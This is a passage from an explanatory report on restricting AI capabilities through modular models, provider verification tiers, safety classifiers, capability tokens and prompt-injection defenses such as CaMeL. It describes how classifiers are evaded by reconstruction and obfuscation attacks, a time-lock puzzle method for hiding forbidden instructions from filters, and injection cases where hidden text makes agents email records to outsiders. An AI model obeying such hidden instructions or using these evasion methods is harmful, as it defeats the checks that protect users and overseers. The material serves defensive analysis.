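Shilov and colleagues also measured how much unlabeled material leaks into the rest of a model. They trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as restricted, and left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabeled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1 percent of the unlabeled amount. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, though these models are tiny by current standards.

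### Several modules in one model

Both projects were mainly meant to delete an ability permanently, although Shilov and colleagues pointed out that a developer could keep the full model for trusted users. Roland and colleagues designed their method for access control from the start. They added four small modules to each layer of an 800-million-parameter model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

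When the model trains on virology text, the shared core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the text, but the core does so only half the time. On a fifth of the general text, the software also switches on a random module, so that the core works equally well with or without one. To serve a user, the provider runs the core plus the modules that user is allowed to use.

The main measure is the compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means a model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did after 60 percent of its training. It doesn't mean the model has kept 60 percent of its virology knowledge, because knowing general English is enough to help it predict much of a technical paper.

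Roland and colleagues trained five separate models on different selections of the data. On this measure, one modular model closely matched them with a fifth of the training compute. With the virology module on, its ratio for virology was about 0.98. They repeated the comparison at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between allowed and withheld subjects widened as the models grew.

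Low-rank adapters, added to a core that had never seen the restricted text, did about as well as the modules. The modules did better when half of the training text was unlabeled. With every module off, the average ratio for the restricted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both the adapters and ordinary filtering. This may be the most important result in the paper, because a real developer will never label every virology paper on the internet.

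Models with a module switched off also resisted fine-tuning about as well as models never trained on the subject. In a smaller test on children's stories, fine-tuning on a few examples raised the ratio for withheld topics from 0.77 to 0.86 with the module off, and from 0.78 to 0.87 in models that had never seen those topics. With an unlearning method, the ratio rose from 0.84 to 0.98, an almost complete recovery. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data could partly restore the abilities even in a model trained on filtered data.

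A modular model also fails closed, since a virology module that doesn't load leaves the user with only the core.

### Narrowing and withdrawing a module

Modules allow a simple kind of attenuation. If a security firm has access to virology and cybersecurity, the provider could remove virology from its grant just by leaving that module off. Four modules give 16 possible combinations from one training run.

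Combining modules also worked better than combining adapters. The model performed as well on virology with all four modules on as with only the virology module on, whereas performance fell when Roland and colleagues added several adapters together. However, this comparison couldn't reveal the leak that Tan and colleagues found in merged adapters, where two grants weakened the refusals in a third domain, because turning on all four modules left no restricted domain closed. A provider would still need to test combinations of two and three modules.

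The laboratory might need only Nipah diagnostics, which would need a much smaller module than one for all of virology. When Roland and colleagues increased the number of modules from 4 to 20 for the children's stories, allowed and withheld topics remained well separated, although somewhat less than before. But each module needs its own labeled text, and the topics in children's stories are probably easier to separate than diagnostics and pathogen enhancement.

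They also tried running a module at partial strength by multiplying its output by a number t between 0 and 1. As t rose, the model's performance on the module's subject improved steadily, while its general performance stayed the same. Steering vectors are much less predictable, since increasing their strength can make harm rise and then fall.

Running a module at partial strength is still a doubtful form of attenuation. Half strength makes the model worse at all of virology, but the laboratory needs full quality on a small part of it. As in the toy example, adding a fraction of a module's output can also move a request across a refusal threshold in either direction. Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicts text, so their smooth curves don't show how partial strength affects refusals.

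They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Most refusals come from that training. If a developer did it with the virology module on, some refusals might end up in the module and disappear when the provider switched it off.

Revocation works as it does for private experts, with the same need to reject saved values once the permission has changed.

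In these systems the provider controls which parts are switched off, but somebody else may have the right to withdraw permission. *FlexOlmo* (2025) addresses organizations that want to contribute private data to a model without handing it over. They may need to limit which users benefit from the data, and to remove its influence after training if the right to use it expires. Removable parts suit these needs well because the provider can withdraw one data source without retraining the whole model. The data's owner would still have to trust whoever runs the model to remove the part.

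Even a perfectly separated module controls access only to what the model learned in training. Shilov and colleagues expect their method, like data filtering, to be vulnerable when a user supplies the missing information in the prompt. Someone without access to the virology module could paste in a virology paper and ask the core model to explain it, and the core model would use all its general reasoning ability to do so.

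## Enforcing a grant at the service that runs the model

Most controls inside a model rely on something else to identify the user first. A deployment gate, which sits between the user and the model, does this and decides what each request may obtain. It usually combines a record of what each account may do with a set of classifiers, usually smaller models that detect whether a request or an answer belongs to a restricted category. A gate can also catch a user who pastes a virology paper into a model that never learned virology, because the classifier reads the pasted text too.

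In outline, the service answers a request if the classifier finds nothing restricted in it, or if the account has a grant for whatever the classifier found. The service needs the classifier to identify which requests require a grant, and without the record of grants it would have to block restricted requests from everyone, including the vaccine laboratory. AI companies have published their most detailed rules of this kind for cybersecurity, so the security firm is a better example here than the laboratory.

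### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the cyber safeguards on the company's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models for security professionals it has vetted. The program had one level of access until October 6, 2026, and now has three. (A penetration test is an attack on a system with its owner's permission.)

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Approved users |
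|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a reported flaw is real | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits and other offensive tools | Organizations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, research into the most severe techniques | Organizations | Up to 25 |

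Every tier bars certain activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. These resemble the hard limits that Siddiqui and colleagues wanted, although the last one stops only attackers who state their intent. The program also keeps the safeguards for other subjects, so a firm with Specialized Access gets the same biology refusals as anybody else.

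Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can cite an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly cataloged flaw. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government, and applicants must list what they can't do with Red Team Access. This list applies least privilege well because it makes applicants show that the smaller grant isn't enough.

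For most business customers, an administrator has to assign an approved tier before anyone can use it. The administrator can assign it to a workspace (a separate area of the company's account with its own members) or to a role such as "penetration tester". Anthropic advises customers to keep each tier in its own workspace and to grant access only to staff who need it. Customers on the Team plan can't follow this advice because their access covers every user.

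For the two higher tiers, every administrator counts toward the cap on users, even one who never runs a test. This is sensible because administrators control who gets access. A company that goes over its cap loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

The rules for credentials are stricter than those of most online services. An API key is a bearer token, a secret string that a program sends with each request. In Anthropic's developer console, Defense Access currently accepts only API keys that expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it will accept no API keys. The two higher tiers already require administrators to turn them off. Anthropic instead recommends workload identity federation, in which the customer's computing platform confirms a program's identity and the program receives a short-lived credential.

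This covers only work on the customer's own systems and independent bug hunting. A firm that wants to serve clients needs a separate approval for each service. It can get one for a managed service, where its staff use the model, review the finished work and give it to the client. The client never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products that restrict customers in the same way, but not yet for products that let customers write prompts.

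### OpenAI's switch on each request

OpenAI began a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. When the company expanded it in April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models do toward verifying who gets access. The program is now part of the Daybreak product line and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis, while Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and is open only to organizations.

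OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows that removing a service's safeguards can grant little if the model itself still refuses. OpenAI tested its models on advanced requests it had written, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5 percent of them with the usual safeguards. It completed only 2.0 percent under Daybreak Blue, which removed the outer safeguards, because its training still made it refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and which only Daybreak Red customers can use, completed 95.0 percent. The test is OpenAI's own and measures willingness to respond, but these limitations are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

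The Red tier therefore relaxes a filter and also grants access to a different model. The grant is about as easy to name and check as access to a tool, because the service only has to confirm that a request for that model comes from an approved organization.

A tier can still permit different things on different models. According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but has no effect on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which requires Daybreak Red for that. On GPT-6 Astra, a Blue user gets reduced refusals only if the user's organization also has Red approval. Having a tier permit less on stronger models is a reasonable precaution, but it means customers can't tell from the tier's name what it permits.

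By the standards of capability security, Daybreak's best feature is that reduced refusals are off by default and apply only to requests for which someone turns them on. Users do this with a switch in Codex, OpenAI's coding application, and programs do it by setting a request field to the name of the tier they want. Choosing the tier for each request avoids the ambient authority of Hardy's compiler and of LOCKET. While a security firm's agent reads web pages, it can't be tricked into using the firm's grant unless the field is set.

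GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on November 5, 2026, requires an approval in addition to Daybreak Red. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reported that the company was starting with a small number of customers because of the damage the model could do in the wrong hands. A program that calls the model must use a key from an approved project and connect from an approved internet address. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* adds that the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training is useful, but it only gives the model a tendency to stay in scope, while the address list restricts access regardless of how the model behaves.

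### Classifiers that read the exchange

Apart from the model's own refusals, a tier relaxes blocking by classifiers. Anthropic's published work on classifiers covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so its cyber classifiers may perform better or worse than the figures below.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original design. The developer writes a "constitution" that defines which kinds of content are harmful and which are permissible, then generates many artificial examples from it. The developer trains one classifier on these examples to screen prompts and another to screen answers as the model writes them. To change what the classifiers allow, the developer edits the constitution and repeats the process. The constitution thus specifies what the general rules permit, the set that Tan and colleagues called R_G.

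The design raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways attackers got around it. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters a harmful question through something innocent, such as the functions of a computer program, and the model has to reassemble it. In an obfuscation attack, the model answers in disguised terms, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looks harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the question.

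These tricks make the model's answers less accurate. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2 percent normally, but 32.3 percent under one such attack and 49 percent under another. The gap between the two attacks suggests that a patient attacker could find a disguise that harms the answers less.

Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. They paid people to attack it with eight forbidden questions and counted an attack as a high-risk success if it got detailed answers to more than five. The old pair of classifiers had allowed 13 such successes in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier allowed 2 in 226,000. The new rate is about half the old one, but with only two successes the difference could be luck. Getting answers to all eight questions also seemed to take more work on the new system.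 Four attacks did this on the old system, after an average of 27 hours each, and one did it on the new system, after 100 hours.

Reading everything with a large classifier raised costs by half, so the researchers put a cheaper check in front of it. The final version works in two stages:

1. A linear probe reads the activations that the model produces anyway as it writes. It multiplies them by a learned list of weights, adds the results up and converts the total into a probability of harm. During training, the researchers averaged its scores over several neighboring tokens, so that one odd word wouldn't condemn a whole answer.
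2. If the probe is suspicious, a separate exchange classifier reads the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. UNU, the United Nations University, gives the weights as 55 percent for the probe and 45 percent for the classifier, and puts the share of exchanges that reach this stage at about 5.5 percent.

The probe only sends suspicious exchanges on for a second check, so frequent false alarms are acceptable. The whole system cost less than a fortieth as much to run as the exchange classifier alone, and it flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of paid attacks, nobody found a single method that got all eight questions answered in full detail.

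That is the best published result for a control of this kind, but such a method could still exist. An intermediate version had also survived the paid attacks in this sense. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the paid program later broke it with universal jailbreaks (methods that work on most questions in a subject), although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### When almost every request is harmless

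Even a very accurate classifier will block mostly harmless requests if hazardous ones are rare enough. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are hazardous, and its classifier blocks 95 percent of the hazardous requests and 0.1 percent of the rest. It then blocks 95 hazardous requests and about 1,000 harmless ones (0.001 × 999,900), so only about 9 percent of the blocks are correct.

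At a false-block rate of 0.05 percent, the number of harmless requests blocked falls to about 500, and 16 percent of all blocks are correct. At 0.38 percent, the service blocks about 3,800 harmless requests, and 2.4 percent of all blocks are correct. Cutting false blocks therefore helps ordinary users far more than one might expect from such small percentages.

False blocks also mostly affect people whose work resembles an attack. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 harmless blocks hit security staff whom the provider could verify. If the provider exempts them, 400 remain, and the share of correct blocks rises from 9 to 19 percent. The classifier still stops as many hazardous requests as before, provided none come from the exempt accounts. If one does,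 perhaps because somebody has stolen a password, the classifier no longer stops it.

An attacker can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of getting past the gate, 20 attempts give a 64 percent chance of at least one success. Closing an account at its third blocked request would cut this to about 14 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, since a bad disguise tends to keep failing and a good attacker learns from failure, but a gate's effectiveness clearly depends heavily on what the service does after a block.

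With ten false blocks for every true one, though, closing accounts automatically would punish many innocent people, so a person has to review flagged conversations. Verification programs therefore tend to come with data retention. Anthropic requires retention by default and mostly withholds its program from Amazon's Bedrock service, which doesn't yet support human review of automated flags. Identity checks also make bans harder to evade, because a banned attacker can open a new anonymous account in minutes but can't easily get a new passport.

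### Prompts that no outside filter can catch

Better classifiers may keep reducing the number of attacks that succeed, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) argues that they can't reduce it to zero, because for some models an attacker can write harmful prompts that no efficient filter could tell from innocent ones.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make and slow to solve. The attacker has a forbidden instruction and wants the model to read it before any filter can:

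1. The attacker multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get n, then picks a number r and a number of steps t.
2. The key is the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n. Anyone who doesn't know p and q has to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times in sequence. Extra computers don't speed it up. The attacker knows p and q, so they can first replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1), which leaves very little to compute.
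3. The attacker encrypts the instruction with the key.
4. A program that writes innocent prompts makes random choices among plausible next words. The attacker runs the same program but lets the puzzle and the encrypted text determine those choices. They look random, so the prompt looks like any other.
5. The model works backward from the words to the puzzle, solves it, decrypts the instruction and obeys.

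As a small example of the shortcut, let p = 3, q = 11, n = 33, r = 2 and t = 10. The slow route squares 2 ten times, keeping the remainder on division by 33 each time: 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16. The attacker instead divides 2^10 = 1,024 by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 20, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2^4 = 16. With real puzzles, the slow route might take minutes and the shortcut a fraction of a second.

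If the model can perform t squarings and the filter can't, the filter can't distinguish the attacker's prompts from harmless ones, so it has to pass both or block both.

The result depends on four assumptions. The puzzles must be slow to solve, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. The filter must run much faster than the model. It must have no access to the model's internals while in use. And the model must look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds. The theorem proves that such a model could exist, but doesn't establish whether any current model is one. An ordinary chatbot would simply respond to the prompt's harmless apparent meaning.

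Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses tend to become real ones. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, which exploited a flaw that had once seemed just as artificial. Reconstruction attacks are similar to their method but cruder, since they also rely on the model doing work that the filter skips. Even a filter with far more computing time than the model will fail if the model shares a secret with the attacker, but someone would have to build the model that way or tamper with it.

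They also have a theorem about output filters, which applies when the harm itself is hard to recognize, as in a business plan with a subtle but damaging flaw. The theorem is less of a problem for a virology gate, because a laboratory protocol has to make sense to the person who asked for it, although that person may know how to decode a disguised answer.

The paper concludes that filters outside a model can't make it safe. For a guarantee against every possible prompt to every possible model, that follows. It leaves room for a good deal that a provider might settle for:

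- A filter can catch most attacks, including nearly all the ones that people actually try.
- A provider can spend as much computing on the filter as on the model, at least for the riskiest requests.
- A control can read the model's internals, as Cunningham and colleagues' probe does. In the proof, the model has to decrypt the instruction before obeying it, so its activations might give the instruction away. Nobody has proved that this would work.
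- A gate can turn a request away because of who sent it. The theorem is about telling prompts apart by their content, so it doesn't limit what a provider can learn from a passport or a company register.

### Forging and narrowing a grant

Both companies' programs are access-control lists, because each grants access based on what the company has recorded about an account. Neither company describes its program in terms of capabilities, so the comparison with the four properties is an inference from their rules.

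The credentials are hard to forge. Since September 1, 2026, OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts. The key proves it is present by answering a new challenge at each sign-in, and its secret never leaves the device, so a fake login page can't capture anything an attacker could reuse later. This protection against forgery is about as close as an online service gets to Saltzer and Schroeder's tagged memory.

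An attacker with a jailbreak doesn't need a credential, but an impostor who needs one would do better to attack the application process. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public registry, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. But it relies on customers to attest to many of their own security measures, including background checks, and on their administrators to add only the people named in the application. The trusted computing base therefore includes Anthropic's reviewers and every customer's administrators.

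Firms have little ability to attenuate a grant. A firm with Red Team Access can give a new employee Defense Access or nothing, but it can't derive a grant to write exploits against one client's test server until Friday. Only the provider can define tiers, and it has defined very few. In Codex, a firm can write permission profiles that restrict as narrowly as it likes which systems an agent may touch and what it may do there, but these profiles have no effect on what the model will explain. The inability to narrow a grant is a serious gap for firms whose agents hand parts of a job to other agents.

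### Withdrawing two models in one evening

A gate should be good at revoking access, because every use passes through the provider's servers. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. A much larger withdrawal in June 2026 tested how quickly and precisely a provider can withdraw access.

Anthropic released two models on June 9. The German broadcaster DW reported that Fable 5 was available to the public, while Mythos 5 was mostly restricted to vetted organizations. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for every customer.

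According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government believed someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic reviewed the technique and thought it trivial, since it turned up a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company wrote that probably no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that it relies on making jailbreaks narrow or expensive and shutting them down quickly.

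The withdrawal was fast and complete, and no customer had a copy that kept working. Redell's forwarder is meant to achieve the same result. But the withdrawal was also far broader than the order, which didn't call for a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. This was probably because Anthropic had no reliable record of its users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, advised companies to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. A provider can only cut off a group that its records distinguish, so more precise revocation requires collecting more personal information about everyone.

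On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which the company had presented as the safer of the two, stayed offline. One reason may have been that it is easier to readmit a short list of vetted organizations than an anonymous public.

The episode also showed that someone other than the provider can cut off access to a model. Hospitals or power companies that come to depend on a model for their defenses could lose it in an evening through no fault of their own. A capability that runs through a forwarder has the same weakness, but its holder usually knows who controls the forwarder.

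### Resold access

Capability systems are designed to let holders pass permissions on, but providers with verification programs try to prevent this because they vet each customer individually. OpenAI bans the resale, proxying and embedding of Daybreak access, and Anthropic can remove a customer who serves clients without approval.

Bans of this kind are not obeyed everywhere. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. The agency explained that hacking software had become widely available and that attackers were combining it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The report shows that a market for resold access exists, and verified access would presumably sell for more there. However, the agency was writing about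 access to models in general, and the report contains no evidence that anyone had resold a Red Team or Daybreak Red account.

Short-lived credentials do little against a willing reseller. They stop a thief who copies a key, but a reseller keeps the account and forwards buyers' requests through it, so the provider sees a valid login from an approved address. Customers of a locked model can lend their accounts in much the same way. A provider can look for signs of reselling, such as one tester working at all hours in four languages, and the caps of 75 and 25 users make a large operation harder to hide. But these measures detect reselling only after it has happened, and buyers keep what they have already received.

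For the same reason, a gate can't confine an exploit once the model has written it. The managed-service rule comes closest, because an employee of the approved firm has to review everything that reaches the client, but it depends on how well that employee does the review. In *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, OpenAI makes a similar exception to its own ban by letting approved partners build its cyber models into products and services for their customers. This adds the partners' staff and software to the trusted computing base as well.

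### Who decides who is trusted

Some critics object more to who runs the gates than to how well they work. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, complained in June that the administration was deciding "company by company" who would get the newest models, with no law, process or oversight. At the time, only about 20 government-approved customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) also quoted OpenAI as saying that this arrangement shouldn't become "the long-term default."

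The companies' own programs are open to the same complaint. A private firm now decides who may use the best tools for finding security flaws, and its customers may include competitors of the applicants it turns down. The rules also favor established organizations. A researcher working alone can't apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, however skilled, and Anthropic's program isn't open to users of its free plan. Attackers can turn to open models or resellers, so most of the burden falls on people who obey the rules.

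Some of these criticisms have fair answers. Without a program, defenders would get the same refusals as the public, and dropping the safeguards for everyone would help attackers too. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. Small testing firms without formal accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access with a year-old business registration, two certified testers and a recent example of their work. Published criteria let outsiders see who is likely to be excluded, which they couldn't do when officials chose 20 customers in private.

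The replies are weaker on accountability. An applicant whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, but the program's rules offer no appeal to anyone outside the company. In June, Anthropic objected that the government had acted without a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and it wanted Congress to write one into law. A rejected security firm could reasonably ask Anthropic for the same kind of process.

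## Passing a grant on and containing what it yields

A security firm with Red Team Access can't give one of its AI agents a smaller grant for a single job, because only Anthropic can define a tier. Web services have had a way to do this since at least 2014, when *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues) described a credential that its holder can narrow and pass on without contacting the service that issued it.

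### Narrowing a token without asking the issuer

A macaroon is a list of restrictions in plain text, followed by a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short string of digits. Anyone with the key can compute the string, but nobody can feasibly recover the key from it.

Suppose a model provider issued macaroons for behaviors, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI does. The provider has a secret key, K, and the vaccine laboratory has a grant for biology answers.

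1. The provider picks a random identifier and computes s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier). It adds the first restriction by computing s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "subject: biology"), and gives the laboratory the identifier, the restriction and s₁.
2. The laboratory's director wants a colleague to have virology only. She computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "subject: virology") and passes on both restrictions with s₂, but not s₁.
3. The colleague gives an AI agent access for one project, with s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "project: Nipah diagnostics").
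4. The agent hands a literature search to a second agent and adds a time limit, with s₄ = HMAC(s₃, "time: before noon").

The second agent sends the identifier, the four restrictions and s₄ with each request. The provider starts from K, repeats the four steps and compares the result with s₄. If they match, the provider checks that the request meets every restriction. A virology question counts as biology, so it can meet both of the first two restrictions.

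The second agent can't remove the time limit, because it would need s₃ and has only s₄. Changing "noon" to "midnight" fails too, because the provider's result would no longer match. Adding "subject: chemistry" would make the token useless, because no request could meet all the restrictions. This is attenuation in the strict sense, and the provider took no part in it after the first step. But the narrowing binds only whoever receives the narrower token. The director still has s₁ and can use it or give it away.

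A macaroon is also a bearer token, so a thief can use a stolen copy. A holder can make theft less useful by adding a restriction that requires fresh proof from somebody else. The director could require proof from the laboratory's login service that a named researcher is signed in, and that proof might expire within minutes. Birgisson and colleagues handle revocation similarly, with tokens that last only seconds or that need a current certificate from a revocation service. HMAC's main drawback is that only the provider can check a macaroon, because checking requires K, and anyone with K can forge one.

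### Restrictions the service can't check

The signature proves that nobody has removed a restriction, but the provider still has to enforce it, and could enforce some of the four restrictions in the example much better than others. The provider can check the time exactly. It can check the subject only as accurately as its classifier separates virology from the rest of biology. It probably can't check the project at all, because a question about Nipah proteins looks the same whichever project it serves.

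Birgisson and colleagues require the service to confirm every restriction before it grants a request. A provider that can't tell projects apart must therefore either refuse everything or treat the restriction as met, which makes it useless. Similarly, if a model has a single virology module, the provider can only turn it on or off, however carefully somebody words the token. The provider could instead restrict use to something it can observe, such as the project's own workspace, but that limits only where a request comes from, not its content.

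Company data raises the same difficulty. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) describes a system in which agents pass one another tokens called macaroons. In one example, a user asks for the average salary of a project's developers. The personnel service has no function for averages, so the token has to permit reading individual records, which also lets an agent look up the chief executive's pay. The system attaches the user's original question to the token and has a language model judge whether the final action fits that question. This may well catch an agent that looks up the chief executive's pay, but it replaces an exact check with a model's judgment.

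### Permissions on an agent's data

Capabilities already work in one area of AI, controlling the tools and data that agents use. The threat in this area is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) points out that an agent connected to email, a database and a command line usually has the authority of all three during every task. Text in an email can then trigger a command, which makes the agent a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

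The best-known defense is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google and Google DeepMind, published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) clearly explains how CaMeL works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting.

1. A privileged model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program: read the channel, extract the address, send the message.
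2. Ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the program. It passes the channel's messages to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return an address.
3. The interpreter tags the address with its sources and with the people who may read it. Anything computed from the address inherits the tags.
4. Before the message goes out, a policy written in code checks the tags on the recipient and the text, and allows or blocks the call.

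An instruction hidden in the channel can't add a step, because the program was complete before the channel was read. It can still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong address, so the tags record where a value came from. A policy might use them to refuse to send a message to an address from an untrusted source, or to change a password unless the new one came from the user.

The CaMeL paper calls these tags capabilities, but they are labels that the interpreter checks. A capability in Hardy's sense is something a program holds and presents. The tags still share the most important property of Hardy's capabilities, which is that programs can't forge them. Neither of CaMeL's models can write a tag.

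### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, chat and travel work, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. Later tests by other groups confirmed CaMeL's security but found that it reduced task completion much more. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59.

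In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested several defenses on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. In Progent, a rival defense, the agent's own model writes the policy on which tool calls to allow. The figures are totals or averages over all 15 models.

| Defense | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Ordinary tasks completed | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
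| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

Small models are bad at writing CaMeL's programs. One of them failed to produce a working program in 68 percent of runs, so CaMeL was safe partly because it took no action. Progent's failures are more dangerous, because a mistake in the model's policy lets an attack through. CapLite replaces the model's policy with fixed rules, which use each tool's description to identify the details that determine whom or what an action affects, such as a recipient or an amount. The model commits to its actions before it reads any outside data, and the software carries out an action only if the user's request states those details. Under this strict form of least privilege, if the user describes a recipient without naming one, CapLite has to ask the user to confirm the recipient before it acts. Xu and colleagues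 left such questions unanswered in their tests and counted those tasks as failures.

Better models lose less performance under CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it with five models on a benchmark of multi-step professional work. The success rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. That is still a large drop, though the trend suggests that much of it comes from weak planning and will shrink.

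CaMeL also checks one call at a time, so it has no natural way to express a rule about the whole job, such as "get approval before disconnecting a computer". CaMeLoT adds a check of the program against such rules before any of it runs. It caught all seven unsafe plans that Nikolaou and colleagues wrote for a security team's agent, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result mainly confirms that the added check works.

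### Handing permissions to other agents

Two agents that are each safe can be unsafe together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a Slack summary of job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a hidden instruction to email them to an outsider. CaMeL protected both agents, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated everything in the request as coming from its user and wrote a program that sent the email.

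The tags had been lost when one agent's data became another agent's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues' extension sends instructions and data separately, keeps the tags on the data, and rejects any instruction built from a tool's output. In their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time with no defense, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent separately, and never with the extension. The 0.2 percent is small, but all of those attacks succeeded because tags were lost between agents, and an attacker who knew about this weakness could target it.

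Tags control what an agent does with data, but the agent also needs a way to show a service what it may ask for. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev et al., 2026), MCP, the most common standard for connecting models to tools, gives a caller either full use of a tool or none. The paper proposes "delegation capability tokens", built on macaroons or a similar format, which could let an agent read one folder of a shared drive and nothing else. Each agent in a chain could add further limits before passing the token to the next.

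Veski and colleagues built a working prototype of this. When a user submits a request, a small text-matching model picks the permissions that seem relevant, and the login service puts only those in the macaroon. On sets of up to about 3,100 permissions, the model found every permission the task needed around 91 percent of the time and left out 99.5 percent of the unnecessary ones. In the other 9 percent or so, the agent would lack a permission it needed, which is at least the safer kind of error. Adding a restriction took about 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 0.30 for the usual method of getting a new token from a central service. The services still check each token with the login service before they act, so canceling a request's identifier stops every copy of its token at once, as with Redell's forwarder.

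This design assumes that the agents' software can be trusted and only their models are unreliable. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) drops the shared secret that macaroons use, because any service that can check a macaroon can also forge one. Each agent instead adds a block to the token and signs the block with its own private key, and any service can check the chain of blocks with the matching public keys. A block that tries to widen the permission fails the check. The token can also carry a spending limit and a maximum number of handovers. The scheme rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's tests and added 0.086 percent to the running time of a real multi-agent job. The tests covered forged and altered tokens, so they couldn't show whether an agent would misuse a valid one.

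Such tokens help only once services adopt them, and Prakash cites a scan of about 2,000 MCP servers, all of which lacked authentication. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) adds that a tool which checks tokens must run only on system facilities that respect capabilities. Otherwise the tool can still do anything its own account allows. Semgrep's proposal for the transition lets calls without a token use the old broad permissions until the final phase. This is understandable, but until then an attacker can get those permissions by leaving the token out.

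### Why tools fit and text doesn't

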